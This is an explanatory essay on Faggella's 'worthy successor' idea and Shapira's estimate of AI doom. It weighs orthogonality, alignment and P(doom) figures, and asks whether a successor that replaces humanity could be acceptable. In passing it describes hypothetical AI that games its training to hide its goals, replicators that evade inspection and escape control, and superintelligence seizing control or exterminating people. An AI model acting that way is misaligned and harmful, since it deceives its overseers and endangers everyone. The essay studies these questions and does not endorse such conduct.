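# Daniel Faggella and Liron Shapira on Doom Debates: AI doom, a successor to humanity and slowing AGI

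## The episode and its two speakers

Daniel Faggella and Liron Shapira each host a podcast about what happens if people build machines more intelligent than themselves. Faggella argues that humanity should aim to create a "worthy successor", an artificial mind good enough to take over directing the future. Shapira thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will destroy humanity, and he volunteers with a group that campaigns to pause its development. The two spoke on Shapira's show, *Doom Debates*.

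Faggella and Shapira make an odd pair for a debate about AI risk. Faggella takes the replacement of people by AI seriously and asks what would make it a good one, so a debate with him has to cover more than what machines will be able to do. A guest who doubts that AI will ever be powerful enough to replace people has no need to ask whether it should.

No Doom Debates episode listed from early March to 2 June 2026 has Faggella's name in its title, so the conversation either came out outside that period or has a title that doesn't name him. The positions below come from each man's other public work, and each may have put his differently in the episode.

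### The terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, often called ASI for artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. People who fear extinction mostly fear superintelligence, but they often talk about AGI because they expect it to lead to superintelligence. An AI that can do any intellectual task can also do AI research, and so help build a better version of itself. People still disagree about how quickly that would happen. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discussed this with Shapira in March 2026 on Shapira's podcast *Doom Debates!*.

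Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. An AI aligned in this sense can still do great harm if its makers want it to. Optimists and pessimists disagree a good deal about how hard alignment is. In a 2023 debate that Shapira republished in March 2026, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the problem was basically already solved. Shapira disagrees and expects the first superintelligences to be unaligned.

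P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity or its future, though speakers differ on what counts as doom. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, uses it narrowly to mean the probability that AI causes human extinction, from 0 for no risk to 100 for certainty. She wrote a week after Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. By October the term was "suddenly mainstream", according to Harford (2026) in *The problem with P(doom)*.

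Shendruk objects that no data support the figures and that a percentage makes a wild claim seem scientific. Harford scoffs that people make up a number because there are too many real considerations to keep in their heads. These criticisms seem fair within limits, since nobody has a record of past superintelligences to count. But a number does let two people quickly find out that one of them means 5% and the other 50%, and then ask each other why. This is a more modest use than forecasting, and it's close to how Shapira uses the number.

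The last term, the orthogonality thesis, is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. The usual example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It might understand human morality better than any human does and still not be motivated by it, because a mind can understand a value without holding it.

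The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely the paperclip-maker is, so someone can accept it and still expect that training will in practice produce kind machines. It does rule out one simple reason for optimism, that any mind clever enough to be dangerous would have to be wise enough to be good.

Several of Shapira's guests have taken that approach or a similar one. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build AGI faster, told Shapira in May 2026 that a superintelligence could well converge on compassionate values "even if it starts off kind of nasty". This is weaker than denying the thesis outright, since it concerns where minds tend to end up, not which minds could exist. But if he's right, the thesis is much less frightening. Lumpenspace, an accelerationist (someone who wants AI development to go faster) who debated Shapira the same month, rejected the idea that intelligence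 tends toward morality and argued against the paperclip-maker on the grounds that making paperclips is boring. In his heading for that part of the debate, Shapira calls orthogonality "our core disagreement".

### Faggella and the worthy successor

Faggella has spent much of his career in business research. He founded Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, where he interviews executives about how their companies use AI. According to his company biography, *Daniel Faggella*, he has given presentations for the World Bank, the United Nations, Interpol and large banks and drug companies. His Lifeboat profile, *Daniel G. Faggella, M.A*, also lists him as a member of the AI Futures Group at OECD.AI, the AI policy body of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both biographies are promotional and call him an "unbiased voice" on AI, but he openly advocates a position on what should come after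 humanity.

He does that work mainly through a second podcast, *The Trajectory*, where he asks what the trajectory of intelligence beyond humanity should be. He promises his listeners "realpolitik" on AGI, by which he seems to mean attention to who holds power and what they want from it. He asks researchers, policy people and technology executives what comes after man and how people should define and create a worthy successor. The interviews on the second question form their own series of at least thirty episodes.

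The guests in that series hold different views of AI, and not all of them share Faggella's. Lee Spector, a professor at Amherst College, works on evolutionary computation, which applies variation and selection to software. His episode is titled "The Next Phase of Evolution Is Artificial". Terrence Deacon, a cognitive scientist and anthropologist at Berkeley, calls AI a "deep fake of intelligence". Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, compares AGI to a new type of cell joining the tissue of intelligent life, in The Trajectory's *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life* (2025). He describes AGI as living among other minds rather than succeeding them.

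Faggella defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one could prefer that it, rather than humanity, steer the future. He refers listeners to an essay on his website for the full account.

An AI has to meet both conditions of the definition, so capability alone is not enough. A superintelligent paperclip-maker that displaced humanity would be an unworthy successor because it would lack the traits that would make its future valuable. Faggella's idea is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis. If great intelligence brought moral worth with it, every sufficiently powerful successor would be worthy, and the word "worthy" would be redundant.

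The definition of a worthy successor concerns who controls the future and leaves open what happens to humans once they no longer do. They might die out, merge with the successor, or live on in some part of its future. Faggella spent part of an interview with the writer Robert Wright, recorded on 7 January 2026, on the varieties of succession and which of them to avoid. They also discussed whether it matters if AI is sentient, whether AI would have any use for humans, and two traits that a worthy successor needs.

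Worthiness is also different from alignment. An aligned AI does what its makers intend, while a worthy successor would set the course itself, possibly one its makers never wanted. A company could in principle build an obedient machine with no moral worth, or an admirable one that ignores its instructions.

This puts Faggella near what critics and journalists have lately begun to call AI successionism. Sigal Samuel, writing for Vox, says its adherents think AI is our rightful heir and that we should hand the world over to it, even if we go extinct. They also think it wrong to align AIs with human values, Samuel writes, because AIs could become our moral superiors. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes that definition and objects that it leaves out too many people. Torres says many in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still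 want our species replaced by posthumans who are "extensions of us", people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds. Torres counts both camps as favouring extinction.

Where Faggella falls among these positions depends on how strictly he means the word "worthy". A successionist in Samuel's sense thinks we should hand the world over, but someone who sets a standard first could reject every AI likely to be built this century. In an interview for the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, Faggella discussed whether humanity should eventually create AGI, a question that leaves the timing open, before discussing what a worthy successor is.

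### Shapira and *Doom Debates*

Shapira is a technology entrepreneur and investor who describes himself as a lifelong techno-optimist, except about AI. He started *Doom Debates* in June 2024 and publishes about twice a week, on YouTube and as a podcast. By late June 2026 the show had 170 episodes. He also runs long livestreams in which callers argue with him, and has appeared on other people's shows to make the case that AI could kill everyone.

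Shapira's stated mission is to "raise mainstream awareness of imminent extinction from AGI" and to "build the social infrastructure for high-quality debate". These aims can conflict, because a campaigner has already decided what the audience should conclude. In practice, Shapira argues his own side and doesn't pretend to be neutral. One listener wrote in a review that the result is an argument rather than a polite discussion, and complained that side points often derail him.

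In most interviews, Shapira introduces the guest and then, usually within ten minutes, asks "What's your P(Doom)?", a phrase he prints with a trademark sign. He asked the economist Noah Smith about five minutes in and Byrnes at about eight. He then looks for the reasons behind the number, especially what he calls the cruxes. A crux is a point that someone couldn't change their mind about without also changing their conclusion. The 59-minute debate with Lumpenspace, on whether it would be good for AI to replace us, is a compact example. Shapira asked for the number after four and a half minutes, reached worthy successors two minutes later and got to the orthogonality thesis two minutes after that. He kept the last quarter of an hour for the cruxes and closing statements.

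Shapira sorts the possible cruxes using what he calls the doom train, a chain of claims that leads to a high P(doom). A sceptic has to reject at least one of them, and the claim they reject is the stop where they get off. Some get off early because they think AGI isn't coming soon. Others stay on until the claim that intelligence doesn't bring moral goodness with it, or the claim that nobody will solve alignment in time. Shapira explained the scheme as a guest on the podcast *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, where he also talked about why his own guests, with one exception, never change their minds. Although the debates rarely persuade his guests, the speakers can still find a crux, and listeners can learn from it.

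Faggella is hard to place on this train. The idea of a worthy successor does not commit him to denying that superintelligence is near, that it could have terrible goals, or that it could take over. He could accept nearly every step of the argument and dispute only whether the outcome should be called doom. Shapira had some idea of this beforehand, because he had responded in 2024 to Faggella's interview with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

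Shapira is also an activist. He calls PauseAI "the volunteer organization I'm part of" in the notes to his debate with the commentator Richard Hanania, and elsewhere describes it as the largest volunteer group lobbying for a pause in developing superintelligent AI. In February 2026 he gave a talk to the fellows of a programme for people who want to communicate AI risk to the public, with advice from his experience of building the show. He was also a recommender in the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic.

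### Three questions

Shapira puts the probability of doom at about 50%. At a conference in Berkeley on 6 June 2026, he defended the view that AI will likely drive us extinct against a series of challengers. He argued that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that we won't align the first such systems, and that the outcome would be lethal even if we did. Faggella talked with Wright about his "cosmic p(doom)". The word "cosmic" suggests that he is counting more than the fate of human beings.

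Under Faggella's definition, it could be acceptable for a successor to drive humanity extinct, provided that the successor is worthy. Shapira has said that if the AI companies build a superintelligence they can't control, the universe will be "robbed of all value forever", which implies that whatever takes over will have no value either.

Shapira wants to pause AGI development. Faggella's position is less obvious because he wants humanity to have a successor, but anyone who insists on a worthy successor has a reason to dislike a race, in which the first AI to displace humanity may be whichever was quickest to build. Besides the Worthy Successor interviews, Faggella runs a series on AGI governance. Its twelfth episode featured Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, on why AGI requires new global coordination.

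## How likely each thinks doom is, and what each counts as doom

Shapira puts the chance of doom by 2050 at 50% in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview he gave a couple of weeks after the June debate in Berkeley. He expects most of the danger to come well before then. He thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that by the early 2030s an unstoppable AI would be out of human control, and that people would then all die or lose nearly everything the future could have held. That leaves only ten percentage points for the years up to 2050, so if humanity got through the early 2030s, its odds of doom by mid-century would drop to about one in six. He gave these figures in conversation and hadn't carefully calculated them, so the one in six shouldn't carry much weight. But it does match his belief that the first superintelligences are the ones to fear.

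He treats the 50% as a rough estimate. He says he is flexible by tens of points and considers any double-digit figure sane, including the 12% he remembers Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, giving on his show. He objects to figures like 0.01%, which he attributes to the AI policy writer Dean Ball, and says he uses 50% partly to show how overconfident he thinks people who give such low figures are.

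To explain how anyone can put a number on something that has never happened, Shapira points to prediction markets, where people bet on unprecedented events and some bettors do better than others. The comparison seems to me to show less than he wants it to. Bettors get better because their questions resolve and they find out how they did, but nobody would survive to learn that a forecast of extinction was correct.

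Faggella's figure is harder to determine. Wright (2026), in *AI After Us*, lists "Dan's cosmic p(doom)" without a number as the last topic of their January conversation, in a segment for paying subscribers. So the comparison has to start with which of Shapira's reasons Faggella could accept, given his idea of a good outcome.

### Shapira's route to 50%

In Berkeley, Shapira took challengers from the audience on three claims. The first was that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon. He used "soon" to mean within about ten years, though he would still call 2050 pretty soon. He used "godlike" to mean as astonishing to us as the human society of 2046 would be to a person from the year zero.

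One challenger argued that each advance in AI takes exponentially more electricity, and that a godlike system might need more than the Earth can supply. Shapira replied that the human brain runs on 20 watts, so great intelligence can't require that much power, and that engineers already make solar panels that capture sunlight more efficiently than leaves do. This is a good argument that such a machine is possible, but it doesn't help much in predicting when it will arrive. The challenger didn't expect it before 2032, which Shapira was happy to call soon. Another challenger thought AI was on track to outdo human programmers but expected physical bottlenecks to delay a godlike system for a decade or more. Shapira said he had no special insight into dates and didn't find a few years' difference interesting.

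The claim is fairly easy to defend if the deadline is as late as 2050. His 40% estimate for the early 2030s depends on a much faster schedule, and a difference of a few years matters a great deal to that estimate.

His forecast depends mostly on the second claim, that nobody will align the first superintelligences. Developers train an AI by rewarding outputs that look right, and they have only a limited view of what goes on inside it. Shapira compares the AI to a student who gets an A by spotting clues in the wording of the test, without learning the subject. An AI that cares about people and an AI that has learned to score well can give the same answers while people are marking them. The two behave differently once they have enough power that nobody can correct them.

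A challenger named Ishan thought this assumed, without saying so, that an AI would be murderous by default. He said a new neural network starts blank, with no leaning toward killing people or saving them, so he saw no reason to expect training to produce a killer in disguise. When current models misbehave, he argued, it's because their makers rewarded the wrong thing.

Shapira answered that self-copying superintelligent software could spread across the world as life did. Before there was life on Earth, an observer would have had little reason to expect self-copying chemistry to cover the planet. Shapira thinks one system would be enough, if it came to value copying itself and built a successor without the safeguards. He pointed to computer viruses that spread much further than their creators intended.

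This means Shapira no longer needs to assume that AIs begin with any ill will, which answers Ishan's point about the blank network. But he now has to show that a replicator would escape and outpace every other AI and every human trying to stop it. The virus comparison doesn't establish that, since the internet survived its viruses. Another challenger, Slava, expected future systems to be teams of agents that exchange messages people and weaker AIs could read. Shapira agreed that such a team would be open to inspection, but said a replicator would have good reason to avoid being inspected.

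Shapira admits that current models offer little direct support for the probability he gives doom. He estimates that today's AIs are helpful 99.99% of the time, and says they don't seem to be rebelling. He expects this to change suddenly when they can pursue a goal from start to finish without waiting for a person's next instruction, though he calls this expectation counterintuitive because the trend so far has been good. Someone who expects the trend to continue can therefore look at the same models and give doom a much lower probability.

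The argument also requires an unaligned AI to be lethal. Shapira thinks any superintelligence that doesn't already value humanity would wipe it out by default. The AI could make better things than it could get by trading with people, he argues, and if it wanted to study them, it could study a few and then kill them. Peter Clarke, who interviewed him and had been one of the Berkeley challengers, disagreed. He said that adults don't stamp on ants for no reason, and that loggers leave whole forests alone to protect spotted owls. Shapira replied that people spare ants that aren't in their way, but humans would be in the way of an AI that had a use for all the space. He added that an AI that set land aside for humans would be at a disadvantage against AIs that didn't. Clarke's owl example seems a weak answer to Shapira, since loggers spare the forests only because enough people already value owls.

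The third claim is that even aligned superintelligence would be deadly. Shapira supposes that at least five powers, and perhaps thousands, each have an AI that does what its owner wants. He expects something like a nuclear arms race with many more parties, none of them sure what the others have. If one is about to finish a perfect shield, its rivals have a reason to attack first.

He backed away from much of this claim. He conceded that a single actor with a decisive lead could keep the peace, and that several extremely intelligent AIs could foresee a ruinous war and negotiate to avoid it, so the danger lies in the period before either happens. A challenger named William then pointed out that if AI improves itself very quickly, a lead of one month might be decisive. Shapira tends to expect such rapid self-improvement, or "foom". When another challenger, Marius, asked whether a single winner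 wasn't the most likely case, Shapira said he hadn't thought about it and could go either way. By the time he spoke to Clarke, Shapira had been "somewhat convinced" that the first superintelligences might take over peacefully on their owners' behalf, and he said most of the risk he saw came from their not caring what humanity wants.

The three claims don't form a simple chain in which every link has to hold. The third is a fallback in case the second is wrong. If an unaligned superintelligence is always fatal, the sum looks like this:

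P(doom) = P(superintelligence) × [P(unaligned) + P(aligned) × P(lethal even so)]

As an invented example, suppose there is an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2050, a 50% chance that it is unaligned, and a 25% chance of disaster if it is aligned. The overall chance of doom is then 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or 50%. The second claim contributes 40 percentage points and the third contributes 10. With figures like these, refuting the third claim would lower Shapira's estimate only to 40%, which is well within the range he already allows.

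Shapira's doom train covers the same argument in eleven smaller steps. Some stops correspond closely to the three claims, such as the view that peace will follow once somebody solves alignment. Others are reasons to think an unaligned AI would not wipe out humanity, such as that it won't be a physical threat, won't try to conquer the universe, or will spare us. The last stop is for people who reject this style of reasoning as bad epistemology.

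### Where Faggella could get off

Faggella has little reason to reject the early steps in the argument for doom. A posthuman intelligence fit to steer the future would be at least as capable as the godlike one Shapira describes, though Faggella might expect it much later. He can also accept that the first superintelligences won't be aligned. He and Wright spent about five minutes discussing succession scenarios to avoid, so he evidently thinks a successor could turn out badly.

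Faggella could disagree with Shapira's next step, from an AI that nobody controls to a future with nothing good in it, because for him an AI could escape its makers' control and still be a worthy successor. The third claim matters less to Faggella's question because it concerns obedient AIs fighting their owners' battles, and an obedient AI isn't steering the future. All this is inference from his definition, and he may have further objections to Shapira's premises.

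### Two meanings of doom

Suppose two people agree completely about what will happen. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Doom if any human extinction counts? | Doom if only a future without value counts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control | 40% | No | No |
| Humans are gone, and the successor is worthy | 15% | Yes | No |
| Humans are gone, and the successor is unworthy | 45% | Yes | Yes |
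| **P(doom)** | | **60%** | **45%** |

The first person says 60% and the second says 45%, but they have made the same forecast and disagree only about whether to count the middle row as doom. A listener who didn't know this would think the second person was more optimistic.

Counting value doesn't always give the lower figure. In *My views on "doom"*, Paul Christiano (2023) separates dying from having a bad future, and thinks there is a good chance that humans survive but have a bad future, for instance after AI systems take over. The table has no row for this outcome. If 20 of the 40 points for human control moved to a future in which people live on but nearly everything of value is lost, the first person would still say 60%, but the second would say 65%.

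People who work on these risks run into the problem when answering survey questions. In one survey of AI safety leaders, a respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with no humans around. A third distinguished the case in which humanity deliberately empowers a successor species, which is close to what Faggella has in mind.

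Public discussion is less precise about what counts as doom. When the odds reached a mass audience in September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described researchers calculating the risk of "human extinction", then in the next sentence called their figures the odds of "AI catastrophe". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, takes P(doom) to mean the chance that humans go extinct soon, say within a hundred years.

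An estimate of doom depends as much on the period it covers as on what counts as doom. In *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, Justin Helps gave Shapira two figures, 5% by 2040 and 70% by 2100. Someone who heard only the first would think Helps was far less worried than Shapira. Faggella's "cosmic" figure could cover a very long period, in which case it can't be compared with Shapira's 50% by 2050 without converting one to the other's period.

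### Definition or forecast?

When Clarke asked Shapira to define doom, Shapira defined it in terms of value, though he often talks about extinction. He said he was 50% confident that more than 99% of all future value would be "permanently foreclosed to us". He then offered what he thought might be a cleaner version, that the future will hold less value than the present.

If a worthy successor filled the galaxy with wonderful lives after humans had gone, that might be doom under the first version, because it includes the words "to us", but not under the second, because the future would hold far more value than the present. Shapira had in mind people living happier lives, with more art, knowledge, fun and love, and he didn't say whether such lives would count if they weren't human.

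The difference between the two versions hardly matters to Shapira's forecast, because he thinks the case in which they disagree is very unlikely. He expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to be something like a very clever virus, and doesn't think it would reason its way to caring about anything better than copying itself. That wouldn't be a worthy successor by Faggella's definition either, so Shapira could adopt Faggella's meaning of doom and still say about 50%.

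Changing the definition of doom can change a person's figure by at most the probability they assign to the disputed outcomes, which is 15 percentage points in the invented example. If Faggella held that forecast and showed it to Shapira, Shapira would probably move most of the 15% into the bottom row. That would be a disagreement about what uncontrolled AIs are likely to value. Whether the outcomes in that 15% would be acceptable if they happened is a separate, moral question.

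How much of the gap comes from their definitions of doom therefore depends on how likely Faggella thinks a future with a worthy successor and no humans is, an estimate he would have to supply. If he gives that outcome a few percent, the choice of definition barely matters, and any large gap over the same period is a difference in forecast. If he gives it 30%, the definition could change his P(doom) by 30 points, but he and Shapira would also have a large factual disagreement about how often an AI that nobody controls turns out well.

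## Whether human extinction by a successor could be acceptable

Suppose that in a few hundred years there are no people left, and machines have filled the galaxy with minds that live better lives than any human has. Whether that future would be good is a separate question from whether anyone may cause it without the consent of the people alive, and from whether it would actually happen. Someone could call it good and still think it monstrous to bring it about while people objected, or approve of the whole thing but doubt that such machines will ever exist. Faggella and Shapira hold surprisingly similar views on whether it could be good.

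### Faggella's case

Faggella finds value in what minds can experience and in what they can do. His word for the powers by which living things persist and grow is potentia, which he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. Eyesight and memory would be examples, and so would language. Put as numbered premises, his argument is roughly this:

1. Value lies in experience and potentia, and nothing ties either of them to the human body.
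2. Both have grown over the history of life, and there is no reason to think they stop at the human level.
3. Humanity won't last forever in its current form.
4. An artificial mind could have far more of both than people do.
5. If a mind had enough of them, it would be better for that mind to steer the future than for humanity to.
6. People should therefore aim to make AGI into a mind like that.

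Faggella made much of the same case at a symposium he held in San Francisco in June 2025. According to a Wired article about the event, he argued that people have a responsibility to design what comes after them and that most of the value in the universe is still undiscovered. He said a successor must have both consciousness and autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is a biological term for a system's ability to keep producing itself, which Faggella stretches to include evolving and generating new kinds of experience.

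Each trait rules out a machine that the other would allow. A conscious machine that stayed in unchanging contentment forever would lack autopoiesis. An unconscious program that copied itself across the galaxy and kept improving would have plenty of potentia but no experience of it. That program is close to the clever virus Shapira expects, so the consciousness requirement is the main reason Faggella doesn't have to welcome the outcome Shapira fears.

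A successor could have both consciousness and autopoiesis without being kind, as a conscious, inventive conqueror would. Faggella's definition also requires the successor to be "morally valuable", which could mean either that what happens to it matters or that it is morally good. A newborn baby is morally valuable in the first sense, but that doesn't qualify it to be in charge. Most people would want whatever steers the future to be morally good. Consciousness and autopoiesis are evidence that a mind matters, but much weaker evidence about whether it would treat others well.

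This makes the step to premise 5 the hardest to accept. Even if a machine's experiences were worth more than everyone else's put together, it wouldn't follow that the machine should govern. Premise 3 also helps less than it might seem to, because humanity could change slowly into something else over a million years without an artificial successor. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* favors a future in which humanity's actual descendants settle the planets, even if they do it more slowly and produce less total value than an AI would.

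Faggella's guests have suggested different kinds of successor. In The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a wiser civilisation that uses AI, and this civilisation could presumably include people. A reader who objects to handing the future to one enormous mind might find that more acceptable.

The definition of a worthy successor neither requires living humans to survive nor rules it out. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, the journalist John Koetsier talked with Faggella about the possibility of posthuman bliss in advanced simulations. People in such a simulation could be very happy while having no say over anything outside it. That would be compatible with a worthy successor. It would be very different from extinction, but also from what most people mean by human flourishing.

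### A duty to step aside?

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, the AI commentator David Shapiro (2026) says Faggella believes people have a moral duty to create a superior species and "then step aside". Shapiro used to believe something similar. As far as he can tell, potentia means "the spark of life", and he thinks Faggella sees succession as a kind of divine mandate.

The word "duty" seems fair, because Faggella spoke of a responsibility to design a successor. "Step aside" is less fair, because it leaves out how good the successor must be. Faggella's definition describes a mind so good that one could prefer it to steer, and the notes to The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach* refer to posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future". By that standard, people would have no duty to step aside for a species that was superior only in strength. "The spark of life" also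 doesn't fit the role of potentia in the argument, because it suggests something that is either present or absent. The powers Faggella has in mind come in degrees, and premise 4 requires that a machine could have more of them than people have.

David Shapiro's main complaint is that the view is misanthropic. He says it could be right only if humanity were inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and he asks on whose authority anyone says so. He reads the case as a claim that machines would be more "morally pure" than people, which would be a harsh judgment on humanity. But Faggella's view doesn't require humanity to be irredeemable. He can say that people are valuable and that something else could be more valuable still, much as someone can love dogs and think a human life matters more than a dog's.

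The comparison with dogs isn't entirely comforting, because people have done terrible things to animals in the belief that humans matter more. David Shapiro's other point still holds after the correction. He calls it a non sequitur to go from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos", which is the same gap as the one before premise 5.

Journalists have also conflated steering the future with replacing humanity, though a successor could steer the future while people are still living in it. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, Sigal Samuel describes a worthy successor as an AI so far beyond humans that "we'd actually want it to replace humanity". Faggella's choice of the word "successor" is partly responsible for the confusion, since a king's successor usually takes over after the king has died.

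### Which heirs Shapira would accept

In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Shapira called himself a transhumanist and said he could accept a future with no biological people if it had uploaded humans or digital successors to them. He said of his descendants, "They don't have to have literally my physical genes." He brought up the idea of a worthy successor himself, credited Faggella with coining or popularising the term, and said he was open to the idea in principle.

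Shapira objects to how people use the idea. He named the economist Robin Hanson as the champion of the view that AIs are simply our descendants and that this is fine. In Shapira's opinion, people who start there "open the door too wide" and end up endorsing whatever conquers everything in the next ten or twenty years, even if it has as little value as a cancer.

Lumpenspace, the accelerationist he was debating, was about as open as possible to a successor replacing humanity. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that no biological humans would be left within a couple of generations, and a chance close to zero that nothing of value would be left. When Shapira described his view as one on which any intelligent machine is automatically a worthy successor, Lumpenspace said he didn't care whether it was a successor or a worthy one, because there would be far more value than now in any case. Richard Sutton,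 whose interview with Faggella was the subject of Shapira's August 2024 episode, has urged people to embrace succession and prepare for it. Unlike Lumpenspace's approval, Faggella's is conditional, and Shapira's complaint about leaving the door open applies to him only if his conditions are too easy to meet.

Shapira also proposed a rough test of how far values can change before he stops recognising them. Many past cultures condemned homosexuality, and he expects their members would dislike its acceptance today. But he guesses that at least 20% of everyone who has ever lived would say people today are doing pretty well, if they were given a full description of the modern world. By this test, morality has changed but is still recognisable. He thought Lumpenspace was accepting changes that would make it unrecognisable.

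The 20% is a guess, and a low standard, since a future could pass even if four in five people opposed it. Lumpenspace objected to the choice of judges. He said an Australopithecus would have been terrified by a picture of a city or a museum, and he was glad that such creatures never managed to align us. Shapira answered that an animal like that doesn't form opinions about the long-term future, so the right comparison is with humans of 5,000 years ago. Lumpenspace then asked why they should stop at 5,000 years, when Shapira himself expects the gap between people and superintelligence to be more like that between an ant and a human.

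Shapira answered that humans have crossed a threshold of generality. A person, unlike a rat, can ask what the world will be like in a hundred years, even if a superintelligence would answer far better. If he's right, people can judge at least the outline of a successor's values. His reply is reasonable, though people who can ask a question may not be able to appreciate the answer.

Faggella and Shapira could disagree here about what makes a future good. A successor might be conscious, endlessly inventive and absorbed in experiences no human could understand, yet have no interest in love, fun or art. It seems to have both of Faggella's traits, and if most value is undiscovered, we should expect a successor to be this strange. Shapira would have trouble getting 20% of humanity to approve of it. Both men accept posthuman heirs, but Shapira wants them to carry on something people already care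 about, while Faggella is willing to let them abandon it.

### Whether the successor would be a worthy one

Shapira worries more that no successor that interesting will appear. In a thought experiment that illustrates the orthogonality thesis, he asked Lumpenspace to imagine a "goal engine", a program that works out strategies for reaching any goal and then carries them out. Someone tells it to make tiny paperclips. Shapira asked at what point, after twenty years of this, the program would get bored and stop, given that nobody had programmed boredom into it.

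Lumpenspace replied that no such agent will exist. He compared a thermostat, simple animals, crows, primates and people, and said that goals become more varied and easier to revise as intelligence rises. He said Shapira was picturing a creature with godlike means and "insect-like ends", which evolution has never produced. People even use contraception, although their genes would do better if they didn't.

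These examples all come from evolved animals, which inherited their drives along with their brains, so they are weak evidence about software that people build and train for a purpose. Shapira granted some correlation between great ability and demanding goals, but he didn't think it was strong enough to stake everyone's safety on. He cited Jiro Ono, the Tokyo sushi chef from the film *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, an intelligent man whose aim in life is to make perfect sushi.

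Lumpenspace made a better argument, that machines that wanted more intelligence would outcompete any machine that wanted only to copy itself. Shapira replied that the copier would want intelligence too, as a tool. It would research ways to become smarter, post clever sentinels around its territory and study any nearby aliens in case it had to fight them. Inside that territory it would keep only dumb copies of itself. Shapira thinks people can have hobbies and use contraception only because competition has weakened for now, and that it will become intense again within decades or centuries.

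The copier shows that a machine can seek intelligence without valuing it, which is enough to defend the orthogonality thesis but not to show that copiers are likely to win. Shapira bases that further claim on his view of evolution, in which the patterns that survive and replicate best end up with the resources. Lumpenspace pointed out near the end that several AI labs are advancing at about the same pace, so there may be no single machine that can lock in its goals and then stop improving. They ran out of time before settling the question.

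Shapira's evolutionary argument implies that competition would favour machines that maintain themselves, adapt and expand, so a winner might well have much of what Faggella means by potentia. But the argument gives no reason to expect the winner to be conscious, unless consciousness happens to help it win. An unplanned successor could therefore have great potentia but lack consciousness, the other trait Faggella values, and be worth nothing by that measure.

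Faggella can accept all of this, since his idea is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. He and Shapira probably disagree about how likely people are to create a worthy successor on purpose. That likelihood also depends on whether anyone could check a candidate's worthiness before it took over.

David Shapiro doubts that anything will replace humanity, worthy or not. He argues that people want to go on existing, so no investor will pay for a machine meant to replace them, and that people may use superintelligence to perfect the human form and keep it. But investors can fund a replacement unintentionally by paying for machines that do everything better than people. Shapiro himself raises a version of this, in which people delegate a little more each year until machines run everything, but says only that he isn't convinced.

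### Consent

A successor could be excellent and still replace humanity in an indefensible way. *Why I am not a successionist* gives the example of chimpanzees who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The essay contrasts this with what happened in evolution, where some apes' own descendants became human. The llamas hurt nobody, and their world may be better than a world of chimps, but the chimps still lose their future because of the llamas' decision.

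Most people don't judge actions only by their results, though someone who does might say that the llamas did well. For example, most people think it's wrong to kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Killing or sterilising eight billion people for the sake of a better galaxy relies on the same reasoning, on a much larger scale. This objection applies even if the successor is good, so Faggella can't answer it by raising the standard of worthiness.

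He could answer that no generation asks permission before shaping the future, and that nobody voted for the industrial revolution. Such changes did harm, but they left people who could argue about them and reverse some of them, whereas handing the future to a successor might be the last decision humanity makes.

Consent to being succeeded is easier to imagine if each person decides individually. A commenter on *Alignment and succession*, a post about successionism as an ideology, imagines someone who decides that a future version of the chatbot Claude is more compassionate and poetic than any child they might have, and chooses it as their descendant. It's hard to see what right anyone else has to stop them. If everybody freely made the same choice, humanity would die out without anyone being wronged.

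Some people would go on having children, though, and a successor that respected consent would have to leave them room to do so. Extinction by consent would therefore need unanimity. Without it, the most a successor could properly do is take control of the future's direction. A majority might be able to approve that, as majorities approve constitutions that bind people who voted against them. David Shapiro doesn't expect even a sizeable minority to go along with Faggella.

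At the symposium Samuel attended, the former congressman Brad Carson said that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing and that this option was still open. Faggella told him, "You're a brave man for entering this room!" The remark was good-humoured but didn't answer Carson. Premise 3 of Faggella's argument comes closest to an answer. If humanity can't last in its current form, keeping AI as a tool only postpones the question. But people who want to live during that delay may consider that a good reason to postpone it.

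When Shapira debated Lumpenspace, he put little weight on consent and argued mostly about what the machines would value. He forecasts that the successor would be worthless, so he doesn't have to decide whether a wonderful one would be entitled to take over. But even if he and Faggella agreed on every fact and on a successor's worth, they would still have to settle whether anyone was allowed to build it.

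### Torres's objection

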